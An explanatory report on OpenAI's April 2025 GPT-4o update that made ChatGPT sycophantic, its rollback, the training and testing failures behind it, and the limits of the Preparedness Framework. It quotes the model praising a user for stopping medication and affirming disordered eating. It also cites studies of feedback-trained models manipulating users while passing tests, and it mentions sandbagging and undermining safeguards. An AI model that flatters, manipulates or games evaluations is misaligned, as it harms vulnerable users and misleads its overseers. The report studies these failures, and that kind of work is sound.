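# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the scope of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

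## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025?

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, and users began to complain within a day or two. On 28 April, three days after completing the release, OpenAI started replacing the updated model with an earlier version.

### Background

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to produce replies. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in May 2024. By April 2025 users could choose from six other models, by VentureBeat's (2025) count, but GPT-4o was the default. OpenAI kept the name as it updated the model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch. Each involved new post-training,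 which follows a model's initial training on general text and shapes how it behaves as an assistant.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests. Users in 2025 also called it "glazing". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly distinguish substantive from social sycophancy. In the substantive form, the model's judgement shifts to match the user's, as when it leans towards a political view the user has stated or changes its position because the user keeps objecting. Social sycophancy consists of excessive praise, validation and silent acceptance of the user's framing, and can occur without any change in the model's underlying judgement. Most of the replies people complained about in April 2025 were social sycophancy.

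Sycophancy can look identical to politeness and warmth. "I can see why that hurt" is ordinary tact when an accurate view of the quarrel follows, but sycophancy when it replaces one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes the difficulty of identifying sycophancy from the form of a reply, especially in advice, where there is often no right answer to check against. Users' approval is also a poor guide, because people do not reliably object to sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) broke sycophancy into components and found that one of them, excitement, was associated with favourable perceptions of a model, while obsequiousness was not.

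OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in the version of 11 April, two weeks before the release. The section said that the substance of a factual answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, though the model may sympathise with why somebody holds a mistaken view. When users ask for a critique of their ideas or work, the model should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

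In the document's worked examples, OpenAI permits warmth and objects only to missing or false information. In one, a user shares a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. Both sample replies praise it warmly, but OpenAI marks one as a violation because it never mentions that the poem departs from the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. In another, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The model may offer sympathy and help, but it may not promise that she will, because OpenAI forbids even white lies.

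A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out how OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities and guards against severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people. The new version, which OpenAI had published on 15 April, did not cover flattery.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The Friday entry in its *Model Release Notes* listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.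 OpenAI had expected users to find the change fairly subtle, and it later conceded that its notes had told them too little.

Over the weekend, many people posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies on X and Reddit. Some of the replies were merely absurd. As a joke, one user asked ChatGPT for its opinion of a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and it answered that the plan "has potential", Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

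Other replies could have hurt somebody. An X user wrote an example message from a person who had stopped taking medication and left home, believing that their family had made radio signals come through the walls. GPT-4o replied "good for you" and "I'm proud of you", according to VentureBeat. Another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. The chatbot's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", as quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that credits Bloomberg with the example.

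These are screenshots that people chose to post, so they don't show how often the model answered this way. Several of the users were joking or pretending, but this barely weakens the evidence, because the model could respond only to the text, and a person in real distress could have typed the same words. One Reddit user reported such a case. When told that the user had decided to stop taking medication, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the case, according to the BBC's Gerken in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

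By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. That night Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late the same night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a first remedy.

A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes it together with whatever the user types, so OpenAI can change the instructions for the next conversation by editing the text. The April update brought both a new prompt and new model weights, the numerical values set by training, according to the newsletter Interconnects. To undo the change in weights, OpenAI had to put the older model back into service across all of ChatGPT, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the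 service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The wording of both prompts soon leaked, and *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows how they differ. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The change in wording had suggested otherwise, as had a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Such a workaround has limits. The Decoder (2025) reported a suggestion by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and can't simply be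 switched off.

The full rollback began on Monday 28 April, while the ChatGPT teams met in an impromptu war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to find out what had gone wrong. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users "hopefully later today" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI published its first explanation, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. The post called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said OpenAI had caused the problem by relying too much on short-term feedback from users. The longer account, with a dated chronology and a list of failures in testing, followed on Friday 2 May.

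### Why OpenAI called it a safety matter

OpenAI took the fault more seriously in its second post than in its first. On 29 April it wrote mainly about a default personality that had gone wrong and interactions that could be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". On 2 May it wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including around mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

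OpenAI based its reasoning on how people had come to use ChatGPT. Many now asked it for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier, and 500 million people were using it each week. A default model that flatters its users can give the same bad advice to everyone who brings it the same problem. If one in ten thousand weekly users had told it about a delusion or a plan to stop taking medication, that would have been 50,000 people.

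Later experiments give the worry some support, and they concern ordinary users, not only fragile ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants took advice on personal conflicts from AI models. Those who dealt with a sycophantic model became less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person or that person's point of view less often, which may explain the reduced willingness. The ratings are the more awkward result for a company that relies on users to report trouble, because the people the model misled were pleased with it. People noticed the April update because its flattery was so crude, and a milder version might have drawn far fewer complaints.

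### What the rollback restored

OpenAI publicly referred to the version of GPT-4o it restored only as an earlier one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company internally called the April update HH and the restored version, released in late March, GG. OpenAI had announced an update on 27 March, saying that GPT-4o now felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* says instead that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024. The company's release notes fit the New York Times account better. They list two updates to GPT-4o between November and the April release, on 29 January and 27 March, and the 29 April entry says that OpenAI reversed only "the most recent update".

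OpenAI returned its users to GG, a version that its own chief executive had called too sycophantic the day before the rollback began. That Sunday night, Altman complained about the last couple of updates, and the latest two were HH and GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count GG among the versions he meant, and eWeek, reporting on the rollback, traced the problem to the March update. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

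The problem may well predate GG. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG could explain these emails only if they all arrived in the last five days of March. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April release.

ChatGPT sounded more sober after the rollback in one published test. Nolan described a screenshot from the weekend of HH in which a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it called this "incredibly powerful". When a reporter for CNN (2025) later asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, it replied that no evidence supports the literal divinity of any human. But the reporter asked a question, whereas the earlier user declared a belief, which a sycophantic model is prone to endorse.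 Her easier test is therefore weak evidence that GG would have resisted endorsing a declared belief.

The rollback removed the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o but did not end the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's release notes list only one later change to GPT-4o, a 12 May adjustment to its instructions for making images. GPT-4o was still the default through the spring and early summer, when some users came to serious harm. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

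## Why did training produce flattery, and why did testing miss it?

OpenAI says the April update flattered users because its training gave too much weight to their approval. None of the company's checks before release measured sycophancy, and it released the model even though some of its testers thought something was off. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI's second post, published on 2 May 2025.

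### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains a base model, which has learned only from general text, to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely.

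The rating combines several reward signals, which OpenAI says include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which answer rates higher when the signals conflict, for example when a user would rather not hear the correct answer.

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers,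 so it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone altering the primary signal itself. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the two weights sum to 1 and user feedback has weight *w*, the totals are:

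- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.375, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above that. At 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66.

A lead of 0.02 looks negligible, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In it, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to the original probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that the model originally gave each answer half the time and that β is 50, which is also an invented figure. The example then comes out like this:

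| Weight on user feedback | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 99% |

Changes that look harmless individually can also produce flattery when combined. If two changes each raise *w* from 0.25 to 0.32 on their own, either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Together they raise *w* to 0.39, which puts the flattering answer ahead.

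### Gaps in the explanation

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer internal finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account includes the evidence. OpenAI did not say how it weighted its reward signals or what its primary signal was. It also did not report an ablation, which means retraining the model with one change removed to see whether the flattery goes away. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed. OpenAI also did not explain how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal.

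OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broad effect plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the question, which made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when the user needed correcting. A developer could easily miss such an effect. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that testing memory requires invented users who span normal use, and that covering all of it is almost impossible.

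It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In its 2 May post, OpenAI wrote that the update introduced it, and Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently not used the data this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. But on 29 April, OpenAI had written as if thumbs feedback were a regular part of teaching its models. Both statements can be true if the company had previously used the feedback less directly.

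Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o in other ways, too. People involved in its training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices (*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, carried by To Vima). Earlier training of this kind might explain why the version OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic, which a signal first introduced in the April update can't explain.

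### Does training on approval cause sycophancy?

Experiments show that training on user ratings can teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small, safety-trained model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Another language model played the users, so the experiment can't measure how often real people reward harmful advice, but it suggests that a small minority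 would be enough to teach a model to give it.

The closest parallel with real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward from the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained three otherwise identical models, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each model then answered at least a million prompts. At a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness scores fell by 4%; at 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness scores fell by 16%. The replies became more cheerful. The model with the 0.3 weight also began ending conversations needlessly, with phrases like "bye, sending love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

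Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and they studied heart reactions rather than thumbs-up ratings. But they varied one weight and held the rest of the training constant, and OpenAI's account lacks that kind of evidence.

Shapira and colleagues work out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. If training pushes only lightly towards high rewards, the condition is that answers endorsing a user's false belief earn more reward, on average, than answers correcting it. Data are needed to establish whether people really do approve more of answers that endorse their false beliefs.

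People do tend to prefer more agreeable answers, but usually not by much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In the one with the largest gap, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points. The differences in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. More worryingly for a chatbot that gives personal advice, when users made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. On such claims, annotators recruited in five countries for a dataset on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

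John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Lambert quotes, suspects that sycophancy comes from having the same person write the prompt and rate the reply. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons and Chatbot Arena both collect ratings this way.

Two studies from late 2026 are evidence against approval as the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small open models. Most of it was present before preference training, in which a model learns from choices between answers. That stage raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of social sycophancy, the kind behind most of the April complaints, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to about 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed them by at most four points.

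Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and found that different kinds of sycophancy originate at different stages of training. The base models already deferred to a wrong claim in the prompt, but they largely kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every post-trained version gave in to such objections more often than its base model did.

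These findings do not refute OpenAI's diagnosis. Yang and colleagues studied where the sycophancy in a finished model comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the version before, and their study did not test a reward built from live users' clicks. Their findings do give a reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI never said at which stage it added the fresher data, and if it was during fine-tuning, the new data could have made the model more sycophantic even without the thumbs signal. The research makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but only an ablation could confirm it.

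### What the checks measured

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The scores generally looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked flattery, so they could not have stopped the release over it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

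A standard test might not have caught the problem. Williams and colleagues trained manipulative models that often scored no worse on a published sycophancy test than before. Mixing safety data into the training improved the models' scores on safety tests without reducing the harmful behaviour by much. The April model's flattery was far cruder, though, so a test might still have caught it.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI aimed them mostly at malicious users trying to do direct harm. In April the users were the people at risk. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health, but a model can answer a question about medication correctly and still congratulate someone who says they have stopped taking it. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it ran its checks for severe harm, such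 as help with bioweapons, only on potentially frontier models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the April update was among the handful of candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

A/B tests then provided the strongest case for release. OpenAI gave the candidate versions to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the version OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it daily.

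This was a poor safeguard against flattery because it partly repeated the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then tested whether users approved. Training scores and test results can match very closely. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the reward model that Han and colleagues had trained on hearts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, flattery will also help it pass a test of approval.

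Only the vibe checks, in which experienced model designers spent time with the update, picked up the problem. Some of the designers told OpenAI that the update felt slightly off. Their doubts were not launch-blocking, and OpenAI had to weigh them against good scores everywhere else. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of measurements to look at, and thinks researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

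That inclination is defensible. Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, doubts that people's judgements of a model's personality are stable or reveal much about how risky an update is. But OpenAI could have checked its testers' impressions by writing a few dozen prompts about bad business plans and stopping medication, and comparing the new model's replies with the old one's.

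### The disputed warning

Accounts differ on what the testers said, which affects how obvious that follow-up would have been. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team thought the update felt off, with replies that validated users extravagantly and pushed them to keep talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the reporters, OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than these impressions when deciding on the update.

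Both accounts could be accurate. "Explicitly flagged" may refer to the formal results of the hands-on tests, in which case staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not date the Slack channel, and it may have grown out of the discussions about GPT-4o's sycophancy that OpenAI acknowledges had been going on for a while. The employees were also speaking months later, when they knew how the update had turned out, and people tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were.

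Even so, the distinction OpenAI draws between complaints about tone and complaints about sycophancy is slight. If the testers objected to the tone because the model validated people too much, they were describing sycophancy, whether or not they used the word. By OpenAI's own account, it knew that testers had objected and released the model anyway.

The accounts also differ on what the company wanted. OpenAI cites the positive signals from users who tried the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. Lambert, who had talked to people training model behaviour at several AI companies, reported that user retention was not "remotely on their radar", and he attributes the episode to error. These claims are compatible, since the people training the model may not have been aiming for retention even if the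 company then chose, from a handful of candidates, one that brought users back more often.

The first messages in the Slack channel, the testers' reports and a record of who approved the release would settle most of this. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed the approval process and OpenAI's internal documents on sycophancy among its open questions. Some of the documents may still become public. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

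## Why did the Preparedness Framework not apply?

The framework did not apply to the April update because OpenAI had not committed to measuring flattery as a danger, and because the update was too small an advance in capability to require testing. Either reason alone would have been enough. The previous version of the framework covered the related danger of persuasion, but it probably would not have stopped the update either.

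### How version 2 works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company guards against "severe harm". A footnote defines this as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 has three Tracked Categories, areas in which OpenAI thinks a capable enough model could lead to harm on that scale. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold.

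| Tracked Category | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give novices meaningful help in making a known weapon | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or make one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
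| AI self-improvement | speed up research as much as a skilled engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher would | automate AI research fully |

A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level creates a danger with no precedent. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for that level and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

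Testing begins with automated evaluations. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, with or without the group's involvement, and the board can reverse it.

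### Why the update fell outside the rules

None of these tests measured flattery, so a model could have praised users for stopping their medication without scoring higher on bioweapons, hacking or AI research.

The update was probably exempt even from the framework's existing tests. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that its existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release publicly, but incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures.

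GPT-4o had started far below that threshold. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the original model, says that GPT-4o solved none of the university-level hacking challenges and 1% of the professional ones, with ten attempts at each. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. GPT-4o had improved by April 2025, but even the two stronger reasoning models that OpenAI had just released were below High in all three categories, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. An update that made GPT-4o somewhat better at mathematics and science was therefore very unlikely to bring it to High.

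One weakness of the rule for incremental updates is that OpenAI may need to test an update to discover that its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. OpenAI also decides for itself which models count as frontier models. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. That same week, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. However, a stricter rule would not have helped with the April update, because the update would almost certainly have passed every test.

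### Could OpenAI have tracked sycophancy?

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if its risk meets five criteria, based partly on Meta's safety framework. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The Preparedness Framework does not assess sycophancy against these criteria, but its definitions are clear enough to attempt an assessment.

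Sycophancy is a plausible cause of severe harm if a causal pathway leads from it to that harm. In one obvious pathway, the chatbot congratulates a person with psychosis on stopping their medication, and they stay off it and come to harm. Enough such cases would add up to severe harm. In April 2025 nobody had shown that this was happening to thousands of people, but the criterion requires only a pathway. OpenAI likewise did not wait for a chatbot to help cause an epidemic before tracking bioweapons risk.

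Under OpenAI's definition, a harm is net new if the tools of 2021 could not have produced it at the same scale and cost. People have always had flatterers, and someone with an eating disorder could already find strangers online who would encourage it. But no tool in 2021 could give hundreds of millions of people a personal flatterer at any hour for almost nothing, so there is a good case that sycophancy meets this criterion too.

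The measurement criterion is harder to meet. OpenAI asks for evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Sycophancy tests existed, and a company can easily count how often a model endorses a bad plan, but that count doesn't measure how many people acted on the replies. The tracked categories have the same problem to some extent, since a quiz about laboratory technique is only a proxy for an attack. However, experts can describe the steps an attacker must take and test a model on each one. For sycophancy, OpenAI would need to know how people respond, which it could learn only by studying users.

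Severity is the main obstacle. If the update had contributed to a grave injury for one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, 5,000 people would have been injured. That would meet the definition as written, because OpenAI does not require the injuries to come from a single event. The economic test is much harder to meet. Damage of $200 billion would have averaged $400 per weekly user, which a few days of bad business advice could hardly have caused.

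However, the rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and the real rate would be very hard to find. In a population of 500 million, thousands of people are seriously harmed in an ordinary week regardless of what a chatbot tells them. An investigator would have to separate the injuries that ChatGPT caused from all the others, a problem that would not arise after a large bioweapon attack. OpenAI also said it had set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its examples are terrorism, attacks on military or industrial systems, and loss of control over AI. OpenAI was clearly writing about catastrophes, although its wording could also cover many separate injuries.

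The last criterion requires severe harm that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy. OpenAI's best argument that the April update doesn't meet it is that the company rolled the update back quickly. However, a rollback can't bring back somebody who has died, and it depends on the company noticing the problem. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument about persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, saying it could become impossible to stop because the people affected "would be persuaded not to". Users who prefer a sycophantic model are a mild example. But harm that builds up one user at a time usually leaves a company time to act if it is looking for it. The April update therefore probably fails this criterion, while the case for meeting it would be stronger for a subtler model that nobody had reason to withdraw.

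### Capability and propensity

Even if sycophancy had met all five criteria, OpenAI's usual testing method would have been poorly suited to it. The High and Critical thresholds all describe capabilities, meaning things a model can do or help someone do. Sycophancy is instead a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way without being asked.

Testing capability makes sense when the danger is a malicious user. Such a user will try to get around a model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available settings and tools, to find out the most an attacker could get out of the model. The model's default behavior matters much less for this purpose.

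Testing a model's maximum ability would hide a problem with flattery. Both the April update and the version OpenAI restored could call a bad idea brilliant if a user told them to, as almost any chatbot could, so they would have scored much the same. They differed in how readily they flattered users who hadn't asked for it, which only ordinary prompts could reveal.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework partly covers propensity. It creates five Research Categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. It defines two of these, Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards, as an "ability and propensity". Sandbagging is performing differently in tests than in real use, and Undermining Safeguards includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model. OpenAI cares about these tendencies because they could make its tests and safeguards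 for the tracked dangers unreliable. It also makes weaker commitments for Research Categories than for tracked ones. It commits to study the threat, develop better measurements and share summaries of the findings where feasible.

An appendix to the framework mentions behaviour close to sycophancy. It lists "lying to the user to appease them" as evidence against the claim that a model reliably follows its users' instructions and goals. OpenAI therefore recognised the behaviour as a sign of misalignment, but the appendix concerns models that have already reached High in a tracked category, and GPT-4o had not.

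### Would the 2023 version have caught the update?

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, had four tracked categories, and persuasion was one of them. OpenAI defined it as risks related to "convincing people to change their beliefs", or to act on them, and rated models on four levels:

- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper.
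- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically.
- Critical: able to make almost anyone "take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest".

OpenAI could release a model if it was rated medium or below with its safeguards in place. GPT-4o was "borderline medium" on persuasion in 2024. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) and *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) rate those models medium.

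The tests behind these ratings measured whether a model could move people, or other models, towards a chosen position. For GPT-4o, OpenAI compared AI-written articles and AI chatbots with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each shifted participants' political opinions. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which put the text model just inside medium. In a separate study of more than 3,800 participants, the voice model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person, so OpenAI rated voice low.

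OpenAI reported GPT-4.5's results in two games against GPT-4o. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and talked GPT-4o into giving away some of an imaginary $100 in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In the other, it won 72% of the time by getting GPT-4o to say a word without identifying it as the secret word.

A sycophantic model would not stand out in any of these tests. It makes people more confident in what they already believe, so a test that looks for a change of opinion might record no effect when the model affirms someone's delusion. In the con-artist game, a model that agrees too easily behaves more like the victim than the con artist. A model reaches the Critical level only if it can persuade almost anyone, although the definition otherwise seems to describe a person whom ChatGPT encourages to stop taking medication.

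Even a bad result on a persuasion test would probably not have stopped the release, because the model could have become noticeably more persuasive and still been rated medium risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have tested the update at all, since the 2023 version of the framework also called for new tests when capabilities changed, such as after a doubling of the computing power used in training.

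The older framework could also have covered the problem through OpenAI's promise to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet listed. In the GPT-4.5 report, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach to testing persuasion, because the influence campaigns it had detected often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". It had also noticed early testers of GPT-4o using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", but it discussed this under societal impacts and not as part of its framework tests.

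With more time, this work might have produced a test for unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. In version 2, OpenAI removed both persuasion and the search for unknown risks. It said it would continue studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", but the findings could not block a release.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Outside criticism of version 2 began more than a week before the flattering update appeared, so it was not about sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had led its testing for dangerous capabilities, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. In a post on X quoted by Goldman and Kahn, he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

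Adler was referring here to versions of a model trained specially for testing, not to updates like the one in April, although that update was also a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that companies should train these versions, each designed to show how far a model could go with a dangerous ability such as designing a bioweapon, and that they would otherwise underestimate the risk.

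The two texts largely support him. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI promises to test a model that hardly ever refuses, which "may require a separate model variant", and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do "if the weights will be released". The change log describes this as more detail about testing methods and doesn't mention a weaker commitment. Mowshowitz also warned readers that the log was incomplete.

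OpenAI's wording implies that it wants its tests to reflect what an attacker could really do, and an attacker who can't retrain a model can't use abilities that only retraining would bring out. This defence is reasonable while the weights stay secret and OpenAI controls who can fine-tune the model, but it is weaker if somebody steals the weights.

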